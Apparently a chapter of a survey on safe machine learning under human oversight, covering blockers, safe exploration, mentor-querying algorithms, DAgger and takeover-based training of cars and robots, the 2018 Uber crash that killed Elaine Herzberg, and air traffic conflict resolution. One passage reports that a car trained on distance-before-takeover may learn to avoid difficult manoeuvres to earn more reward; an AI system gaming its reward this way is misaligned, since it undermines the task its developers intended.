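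Model-based agents learn to predict the results of their actions, so they can reject a plan without trying it. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined this approach with a blocker. The agent learned a model of its environment, used it to compare random sequences of actions, and took the first step of the best one. After 200 episodes, it switched to ordinary trial and error, starting from the successful runs. A person blocked dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps before the blocker replaced her.

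The researchers counted catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal without entering fire or water.

| Method | Catastrophes, fire | Catastrophes, water |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error alone | 162 | 188 |
| Trial and error with a blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with a blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination was much safer than either part alone, but catastrophes still happened in worlds far simpler than an Atari game. Prakash and colleagues deliberately used a blocker that was not yet fully accurate. In the water world, the blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the model-based agent caught every dangerous action in the held-out test set, and its only errors there were false alarms, yet the agent still entered the water 22 times. The test set may have been too small, or the agent may have reached situations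 that the test set did not cover.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used prediction to check for danger directly. Before each action, their software simulates the next $C$ steps under the current policy and computes

$$p = \max_{1 \le c \le C} \bar{B}(\hat{s}_{c-1}, \hat{a}_{c-1}, \hat{s}_c).$$

Here $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{a}$ are predicted states and actions, and $\bar{B}$ is the probability of catastrophe, averaged over several blockers and several learned models of the environment. If $p$ reaches a threshold, a planner looks for a safer action.

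Xu and colleagues show why looking ahead helps with a task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the easy version, the puck can stop from full speed in one step. In the harder version, its top speed is 0.025 units per step and its speed can change by only 0.002 per step, so stopping takes 13 steps. Their adaptation of Saunders's scheme, used for comparison, prevented catastrophes in the easy version but failed in the harder one and in three tasks with simulated robots. Looking ahead brought the number of catastrophes close to zero in both puck tasks and reduced it in the robot tasks.

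The engineer still has to know how far ahead the software should predict. Its predictions must also be accurate near the danger, where a cautious agent collects little data. Human labelling took less time than in Pong, at about 0.1 seconds per label and three to five hours in total. To keep it that short, the researchers started some episodes near obstacles and withheld the penalty for hitting them, so that the agent would not learn to avoid them too soon. They could do this because the experiment took place entirely in simulation.

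### Exploring within a stated constraint

If engineers can state the danger as a measurable limit, the agent may not need a person to watch it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) assumes that a decision $x$ is safe when $q(x) \ge 0$. The function $q$ is unknown at first, but the agent can take noisy measurements of it. The paper uses "interactive machine learning" for any program that makes decisions and learns from the results, whether or not a person corrects it.

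Their method needs a few decisions that are known to be safe and a limit, $L$, on how quickly $q$ can change. Suppose that a known safe decision $z$ has a safety margin of at least $l(z)$. A new decision $x$ at distance $d(x,z)$ must then be safe if

$$l(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0.$$

For example, suppose a rover on Mars has measured a slope at least 6 degrees below the rover's limit, and the slope can't change by more than half a degree per metre. Then no slope within 12 metres can exceed the limit. The method also excludes places that the rover can't reach or leave safely, so the rover doesn't get stuck somewhere that is safe only for the moment.

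The method works as an add-on to another learning algorithm. If the algorithm proposes a decision that isn't yet known to be safe, the add-on takes measurements at safe points nearby until it can approve the decision or rule it out. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, every decision the agent tries is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

An engineer could choose a very small $\delta$ without widening the safety margin much, because the margin depends on the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Reducing $\delta$ from one in 20 to one in a billion raises that logarithm only from 3 to about 21. But the guarantee depends on $q$ being as smooth as the engineer assumes, and the chance that she is wrong about this is surely much greater than one in a billion.

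In simulations based on real terrain maps of Mars, the method found a first safe route with 30% as many measurements as an earlier method that explored without regard to the destination. Turchetta and colleagues did not use $L$ in these experiments, because it is hard to estimate in practice, and they replaced the theorem's margin with a narrower one that had worked before. The proof therefore does not cover the version they tested.

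This approach works better for avoiding steep slopes than for avoiding collisions with pedestrians. A slope usually changes gradually, and a rover can measure it with an instrument and stop to take another reading. In Saunders's scheme, the overseer only has to recognise a catastrophe when she sees one coming, without defining it in advance.

### Asking a mentor for help

An agent might also decide for itself when to ask a person for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of $T$ steps, the agent receives an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what she would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes this payoff because in reality one sees only whether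 a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The chance of getting through all the steps is the product of the payoffs. Small risks add up quickly: a 99.9% chance of surviving each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor by subtracting its overall chance from hers. This difference is called the regret:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

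where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. They want the expected regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of the steps.

Their first assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one input is almost as safe for a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This can happen when the possible inputs fall into many small sections and the right action in each is unrelated to the right action in the others. The agent then has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate over many steps.

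They therefore also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how varied its policies are. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be partly random, meaning that no set of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely.

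The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. Usually it picks a policy according to these weights and follows it. On some steps, chosen at random, it asks the mentor for help instead. It also asks when the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor has demonstrated the action the algorithm is about to take. The random requests make wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do.

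For two possible actions and inputs described by $n$ numbers, the expected regret and the expected number of questions $|Q_T|$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le c_1\,\frac{L\,d\,\log T}{\sigma\,T^{1/(2n+1)}}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|Q_T|}{T} \le \frac{c_2}{T^{1/(4n+2)}}\left(D^n + \frac{d\,\log T}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the policy class, $D$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The second bound limits the share of steps on which the algorithm asks the mentor a question. Both this share and the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. The extra chance can shrink despite the additional steps because the algorithm is given $T$ in advance and applies a stricter distance check in a longer run.

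The bounds shrink very slowly when $n$ is large. Counting only the powers of $T$, in a run of a million steps with $n=1$, the $T$ factor in the regret bound is 0.01 and the agent asks on about 10% of steps. With $n=10$, the factor is 0.52 and the agent asks on 72% of steps. Reducing that factor to 0.01 would take $10^{42}$ steps. These are worst-case limits, so a real system could do much better, but an engineer can't use them to show that a ten-dimensional system is safe.

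The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the mentor is safe. If she causes accidents, an agent that does almost as well as she does will cause them too. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to abandon the application. The guarantee also assumes that the mentor's policy stays fixed, but the machine learning experts who labelled the same web pages twice changed about 18% of their labels. The algorithm can take a very long time to run because it has to consider every candidate policy. The guarantee is only about avoiding catastrophe, so an agent that never does anything useful could satisfy it.

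*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last omission. Its agent has to earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent to the start. The paper gives the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, which the agent can't tell apart without help.

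Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can keep both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions growing more slowly than $T$. An early catastrophe that eliminated all later reward would create a shortfall roughly proportional to $T$, so the probability of such a catastrophe must approach zero as $T$ grows. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, since a real agent probably never sees exactly the same situation twice. Their bound has the same weakness as before when $n$ is large.

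In both proofs, the mentor answers before the agent acts. Saunders and colleagues could slow down an Atari game to give the overseer time, but they acknowledge that some real tasks are too fast for a person to intervene.

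## Driver and operator takeovers in training cars and robots

Researchers cannot pause a moving car while a mentor considers an answer. When they train cars and robots in the real world, they therefore put a person at the controls to take over if the machine is about to make a mistake. The takeover prevents the mistake, and the learning algorithm can also learn from it.

Many of these methods grew out of imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert. The simplest form is behavioural cloning. Engineers record a person driving, pair each camera image with the driver's steering at that moment, and train a model to predict the steering from the image. Researchers used it for lane keeping as early as the 1980s. The model doesn't drive until training is over, which keeps training safe but causes problems afterwards.

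### Why copying a good driver fails

A good driver stays near the middle of her lane, so her recordings contain few pictures taken from the edge. A model trained on them will make small errors and drift. Its camera then shows a view that is rare in the recordings, so it steers a little worse and drifts further. Testing the model on more recordings of the same driver wouldn't reveal the problem, because those pictures also come from the middle of the lane.

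Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a journey consists of $T$ decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. If the model disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, then

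$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Roughly, the square arises because one mistake can add cost at every later step. The chance that the model first goes wrong at any particular step is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers, and incurs the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one. Adding this up over the journey gives at most $\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, or about half of $T^2\epsilon$.

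Some problems are this bad, including an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. In it, a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The model sees the correct previous item during training, but only its own prediction in use. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a run of 1,000 items if it always saw the correct previous item. When it sees its own predictions instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives 47 mistakes for 1,000 items and 176 for 2,000, almost four times as many.

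### Collecting corrections where the learner goes

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). An expert drives first, and a model learns to copy her. Then the model drives, and the expert indicates what she would have done at each moment. The software adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new model on everything. After several rounds, the engineers keep the model that does best on validation data. In the early rounds, the algorithm can let the expert choose some actions, so a poor model doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

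If the algorithm runs for enough rounds, at least one of the models it produces satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + c.$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the journey. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

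The proof starts with a journey on which the expert makes every decision. The decisions are then handed to the model one by one, starting with the first. Each handover adds at most $u$ if the model disagrees with the expert there, which happens with average probability $\epsilon_N$. There are $T$ handovers, so the total grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

In the following example, a model makes five decisions a second and disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 decisions. One wrong action adds at most 5 to the total loss, as much as a second of bad driving. The table leaves out the constant $c$.

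| Journey | Decisions | Limit on extra cost, behavioural cloning | Limit on extra cost, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min 20 s | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 6 min 40 s | 2,000 | 400 | 1 |
| 33 min 20 s | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

After half an hour, the limit for behavioural cloning equals the total for getting every decision wrong, so it guarantees nothing. The comparison is somewhat biased towards DAgger because it uses the same error rate for both methods, and DAgger's model probably has a harder task, since it has to learn recoveries as well as ordinary driving. But even if DAgger's error rate were ten times higher, its limit for the longest journey would be 50.

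The more serious limitation is that $u$ can be large. If the expert can steer back from any mistake within a second or two, $u$ stays small however long the journey is. On a mountain road, one wrong turn of the wheel can end the journey. If a wrecked car adds a loss of 1 for every remaining decision, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the limit back to $T^2\epsilon_N$. DAgger therefore loses its advantage for mistakes that even an expert can't recover from, which are the ones that matter most in a safety-critical system.

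The theorem also assumes unlimited driving in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and strong convexity, a mathematical property that the training losses of neural networks generally lack. Ross and colleagues' experiments needed far fewer rounds. One was in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A model trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because her laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. Its falls in earlier rounds were harmless because the game puts the kart back on the track.

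### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is difficult to use on a real car for two reasons. A half-trained model has to drive the car, and the expert has to show how she would steer while the car does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes her steering less reliable, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. If control switches randomly between her and the model, the car seems to lag behind her movements and she may start to overcorrect. Pilots who overcorrect in this way can make an aircraft oscillate.

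In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the model drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. She then takes full control, steers back to safety and hands control back when she chooses. The algorithm learns only from her actions during these recoveries. Unlike GRAIT, the shoreline tool, it doesn't treat an expert's inaction as approval.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The expert saw the parked cars on a display and had her own steering wheel and pedals. A separate safety driver sat in the car throughout. Training began with 10,000 recorded actions and continued for five rounds of up to 2,000 more each.

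| Training method | Collisions with simulated cars | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging from the reported rates, the first two models each drove about a kilometre. If the third drove as far, its true collision rate could be as high as three per kilometre by the rule of three, so the difference between one collision and none means very little. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves further testing. HG-DAgger also performed better and learned more steadily in their simulations, which used eight obstacle layouts.

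Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate which situations were dangerous. They replaced the single neural network with several and measured how much these disagreed, which they call doubt. They recorded the doubt at the moment of each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often when it started in situations with doubt above the threshold as in situations with doubt below it.

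This makes clever use of data that the expert produces anyway. But the model's doubt, like the colours in BrainCel, doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes confidently. The threshold also reflects only the dangers she reacted to. A footnote in the paper excludes tasks in which the expert can't quickly recognise and respond to an unsafe situation.

### Distance without a takeover as the reward

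In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the self-driving company Wayve used reinforcement learning to train a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car learned from the safety driver's takeovers without copying her driving. It earned reward for its forward speed until she took control, which ended the episode, so maximising the total meant travelling as far as possible without a takeover. The driver then returned the car to the middle of the road while its computer updated the policy.

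In Kendall and colleagues' experiment, the car had one camera and began with random steering. The more successful version first compressed each picture into a short list of numbers. After 11 episodes, or about 15 minutes, it drove the whole stretch without a takeover. A version that learned from the raw pictures took 35 episodes and 37 minutes and needed one takeover, while a car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers. Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each version, and they had already tuned the learning settings in a simulator.

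The driver could also tell the software to discard an episode, for instance when she had taken over because someone else wanted to use the road. Without this option, the car would have lost reward for a takeover that its driving hadn't caused.

Kendall and colleagues point out that the method's training signal fades as the car improves and the driver takes over less often, much as examples of catastrophes became scarce once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them. They also warn that the car may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic, because an easier route earns more reward.

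The reward also depends on the driver's attention. If she doesn't notice the car drifting towards the verge, the distance driven keeps growing and the algorithm reinforces what the car was doing.

### Mobile robots that learn in fifteen minutes

More recent methods combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot this way. When the supervisor takes over with a joystick, the policy learns to copy her action. A second network, $Q$, scores actions and learns from the same takeover by reducing

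$$\left(Q(s,a_h) - 1\right)^2 + \left(Q(s,a_n) + 1\right)^2.$$

When an operator takes over from the robot in situation $s$, her action $a_h$ should score 1 and the robot's rejected action $a_n$ should score −1. HG-DAgger would ignore the rejected action.

The algorithm then spreads these scores back to earlier moments. It requires an action's score to be close to $\gamma$ times the best score available in the next situation, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that leads to a situation whose best action scores 1 would score 0.9, and the action before that would score 0.81. The robot can thus learn from the moments when nobody intervened, without anyone writing a reward function.

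Each training run took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision in a session of under 15 minutes. In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor using only colour and depth images. Peng and colleagues tested the robot 20 times on each skill and compared the results with those of behavioural cloning from a similar amount of human data.

| Skill in the corridor | Behavioural cloning | Training with takeovers |
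|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, both robots followed a person across an empty car park. The four-legged robot succeeded in every test, including sharp turns that nobody had shown it during training. The delivery robot succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests, depending on how the person moved.

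These results are remarkable for 15 minutes of work, but they are weak evidence of safety, because even 20 successful emergency stops out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. Peng and colleagues also don't report how often the supervisor took over on the real robots, so readers can't tell how much she contributed or whether takeovers were becoming rare.

### HIL-SERL and precise work with robot arms

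*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system developed at Berkeley. Robot arms trained with it learned to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt, with high success rates. An operator first guides the arm through the task to produce examples of success and failure, which are used to train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier later gives a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the arm starts to practise.

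During practice, the operator can take over at any time with a device like a joystick. Her corrections go into both the store of demonstrations and the store of the robot's own experience, and the algorithm draws equally from the two. Because the algorithm learns from reward, it can improve on her corrections. Luo and colleagues advise keeping corrections short and specific, because if she repeatedly steers the arm until it completes the task, the algorithm overestimates how well the robot was doing.

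The table gives some of the results, each from 100 trials. The comparison models were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of correction.

| Task | Training time (hours) | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% |
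| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial of all 12 individual tasks, while the comparison models succeeded in 49.7% on average. It averaged 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the other models. By the rule of three, 100 successes in 100 trials put each policy's failure rate at no more than about 3%. That could be good enough for a factory that inspects its products afterwards.

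Luo and colleagues also trained some policies without takeovers, using 200 demonstrations. The success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard part, but flipping an object in a pan still worked every time. Takeovers therefore helped most in tasks that need continual small adjustments.

Luo and colleagues measure the operator's work by the share of time steps in which she controls the robot arm, rather than by counting takeovers. In the tasks they plot, this share fell to zero by the end of training. They used 30 demonstrations instead of takeovers to train the robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because the movement is too fast for anyone to correct.

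For tasks involving contact, a separate controller also protected the arm by limiting how hard the arm could push, so even random movements were unlikely to break anything. The engineers designed this limit in advance, and it worked whether or not the operator was paying attention.

### Handing the corrections to a second learning agent

An operator who has to watch every minute of practice can train only one robot at a time. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the operator's work to a second learning agent, which decides when to help the robot and, unlike Saunders's blocker, also learns which correction to make.

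The agent chooses among three options. It can let the robot's own policy act, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a scripted plan that uses the estimated positions of the objects. When an option ends after $k$ steps, the agent receives

$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j} r_{j} - c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{time}}\min\!\left(\frac{k}{K},\,1\right).$$

The first term is the task reward $r_j$, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty $c_{\text{help}}$ is zero if the robot's policy acted alone and positive for either kind of help. The last term penalizes time, reaching its maximum once the option has lasted $K$ steps.

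An agent that had found a reliable script might keep using it and never discover that the robot no longer needed help. Lin and colleagues therefore withhold help at regular intervals, and they lengthen the next unaided periods if the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. In a ring-moving task, the robot's policy was in control 36% of the time early in training and 91% at the end.

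Lin and colleagues compared their system, UniIntervene++, with HIL-SERL on five tasks, giving both the same training budget. UniIntervene++ needed 29 to 131 minutes per task. They measured each success rate over 60 test episodes.

| Task | HIL-SERL success | Training steps under human control | UniIntervene++ success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83% | 39% | 88% | 0.3% |
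| Inserting a tube | 85% | 40% | 92% | 2.6% |
| Inserting a USB plug | 90% | 52% | 97% | 1.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% | 63% | 87% | 0.01% |
| Folding a towel | 75% | 77% | 85% | 0% |
| Average | 84% | 54% | 90% | 0.8% |

The reduction in human work is far larger than the gain in success. Help still took up 56% of training steps on average, but nearly all of it was automatic. Engineers had done part of the human work beforehand by writing scripts. Without these scripts, success fell to zero on the two tasks where this was tested.

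Lin and colleagues keep a person as a safety override outside the learning scheme. This is sensible because the reward formula has no term for danger. The agent learns when help leads to a finished task, so it would learn to prevent an injury only if injuries also made the task fail. But the person has very little to do, controlling fewer than one step in 100, mostly early in training, and must still stay ready in case the arm does something dangerous. Test drivers of automated cars have a similar job at much higher speeds.

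### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo SUV, with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

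The car used radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Board documents reported by Smart Cities Dive, these sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never classified her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
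| 2.6 | Classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other", treated the object as stationary and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle on a collision course, but held back emergency action |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. KPBS (2019) adds that Uber had not designed the braking to avoid an imminent collision. The developers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms were making the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. They had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever their computer was driving, and they relied on the operator to respond in an emergency.

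At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 18 metres a second. If the system had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car would have hit Herzberg at around 10 miles per hour instead of 39. The alert came when Herzberg was less than four metres away, too late for any driver to respond.

The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The stopping distance supports this conclusion, since a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 50 metres to stop, and the car was about 100 metres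 from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her.

The Board also blamed Uber. Its test programme had no formal safety plan, no dedicated safety staff and no proper operating procedures, according to Streetsblog's (2019) summary of the findings. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

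### A supervisor who seldom has to act

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. This tendency is dangerous because even a system that is nearly good enough can kill someone if its supervisor stops checking it.

Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses one mistake in ten, so an accident happens every 10,000 hours on average. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a mistake only once every 10,000 hours, but the supervisor becomes so used to smooth driving that she misses half of them. Accidents now happen every 20,000 hours on average, so a tenfold reduction in mistakes has only halved the accident rate. Engineers can't calculate the safety of the pair by measuring the car and the supervisor separately, because her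 miss rate depends on how well the car drives.

One crash is not enough to tell how common such lapses are, and Uber's car was not learning from takeovers as it drove. During interactive training, however, a lapse also corrupts what the system learns. Kendall's reward would have counted every metre driven while an operator watched a video as good driving. In HG-DAgger, neither the training data nor the doubt threshold reflects a danger that the expert overlooks. Recording where the supervisor is looking would help, because the software could discard any episode in which the supervisor looked away, much as Kendall's driver discarded episodes interrupted by other road users.

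The experiments with cars also had protection that didn't depend on the supervisor's attention. Kendall's car ended an episode if it exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. At that speed, it would travel 14 metres during five seconds of distraction, while the car in Tempe would have covered about 90 metres. Kelly's obstacles were simulated, a separate safety driver was watching, and the team stopped the test when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. These precautions are the better choice while nobody knows what the model will do, although they make training slower and less realistic, and a car must eventually learn to cope with real traffic.

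### What the Board recommended

The Board addressed all its recommendations to organisations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, which means written policies, regular risk assessments, checks that the precautions work, and staff who promote safety. Arizona had done little to oversee the tests, and the Board asked the state to require each developer to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before issuing a permit.

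The Board also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to make developers submit a safety self-assessment, which had been voluntary, before testing on public roads, a request the agency quoted in its reply (NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, including how the company monitored its operators' attention. Under this last requirement, the supervisor counts as a component that can fail, and an engineer could apply the same standard to the person who oversees a robot arm.

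Uber changed its programme before the Board finished its work. It put a second operator back in each car, added real-time operator monitoring, removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's own braking switched on. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is encouraging, but the estimate is Uber's own, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash.

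## Air traffic control and other control rooms

An air traffic controller usually learns of a problem several minutes ahead, whereas a test driver may have only a second or two to take over from a car. The controller therefore has time to compare solutions, and a machine could learn from the one she chooses. She is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector and gives pilots instructions that they must follow. Between airports, she must keep each pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will break both limits at once unless somebody acts.

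Software already predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts. But Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in use automates the controller's decisions, despite more than five decades of research. They think one major reason is that academics have studied simplified versions of the job.

### Why controllers prefer different solutions

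Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross. The other is heading north and has 43 miles to go. If $w$ is the northbound aircraft's position relative to the eastbound one, and $r$ is its relative velocity, they are closest at time

$$t = -\frac{w \cdot r}{|r|^2}, \qquad \text{when the distance between them is } |w + t\,r|.$$

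Here $w = (40, -43)$ and $r = (-8, 8)$, so the aircraft would pass 2.1 miles apart after about 5.2 minutes. The table shows the effect some possible instructions would have if the aircraft responded at once.

| Instruction | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Eastbound aircraft turns right 15° and passes behind | 5.6 |
| Eastbound aircraft turns right 20° and passes behind | 8.1 |
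| Eastbound aircraft turns left 15° and stays in front | 9.8 |
| Northbound aircraft turns left 15° and passes behind | 9.8 |
| One aircraft climbs 1,000 feet | 2.1, with 1,000 feet between them |

All five instructions satisfy the rule. A controller who expects a slow reply from the pilot may want more than 5.6 miles, and a controller with a third aircraft to the north won't turn the eastbound aircraft left. Some of the variation is personal style.

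Controllers' decisions are harder to learn from than the labels on photographs, because a photograph usually has one right label and a conflict between aircraft can have more than one solution. If half the controllers turned an eastbound aircraft 15° right and the other half turned it 15° left, the average would be no turn, and the aircraft would still be in conflict. A model that learns from several people therefore has to choose one solution rather than average them.

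### Recording one controller's solutions

Controllers often reject advice that is safe but differs from what they would have done. Tran, Pham and colleagues, in *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, tried to avoid this by training an agent on one controller's own solutions.

Their program shows him five aircraft, two of which will come into conflict in four to eight minutes. It marks the conflict, so he doesn't have to find it. He clicks on the path of one aircraft to add a turning point, then drags it. The aircraft will fly straight to the turning point and from there to its original exit. As he drags, the program recalculates the distances and draws a red circle wherever aircraft would still come too close, including any new conflict with one of the other three. When he is satisfied, the program saves the position of the turning point.

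The controller solved 500 conflicts this way. Tran and colleagues used 400 to train the agent and kept 100 for testing. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, proposing turning points and receiving a penalty for each. In simplified form, the penalty is

$$P = \lambda_1 \sum_i c(d_i) + \lambda_2\,\|N - N^*\|.$$

Here $d_i$ is the closest approach to the $i$-th other aircraft, and $c(d_i)$ is zero if that distance is at least 5 miles and otherwise grows as the distance shrinks. $N$ is the agent's turning point and $N^*$ is the controller's. With $\lambda_1 = 1000$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.5$, conflicts normally account for most of the penalty. Once the agent has resolved them, it can reduce the penalty further only by moving its turning point closer to the controller's. The penalty also protects the agent from the averaging problem, because if blending two solutions caused a conflict, the blend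 would usually receive a higher penalty than either solution.

The agent consists of two neural networks. One proposes a turning point from 20 numbers that describe the predicted closest approaches. The other learns to predict the penalty, and its predictions guide the first. In training, the agent had up to 20 attempts at each conflict and stopped early if the penalty fell below 100.

On the 100 test conflicts, more than 65% of the model's suggestions had a penalty below 100, which Tran and colleagues equate with a turning point within about 10 nautical miles of the controller's. That is encouraging for a model trained on 400 examples, but this distance is twice the minimum separation, so a suggestion could count as close and still look quite different to the controller.

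The score is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tran and colleagues state that an invalid solution scores at least 1,000, but the conflict term rises gradually from zero at the 5-mile limit, so a closest approach of 4.9 miles would add only about 20. A suggestion that slightly broke the rule could therefore score below 100 if it was near the controller's turning point. A tool for real use should check the 5-mile rule separately and reject any suggestion that fails, however closely it resembles the controller's solution.

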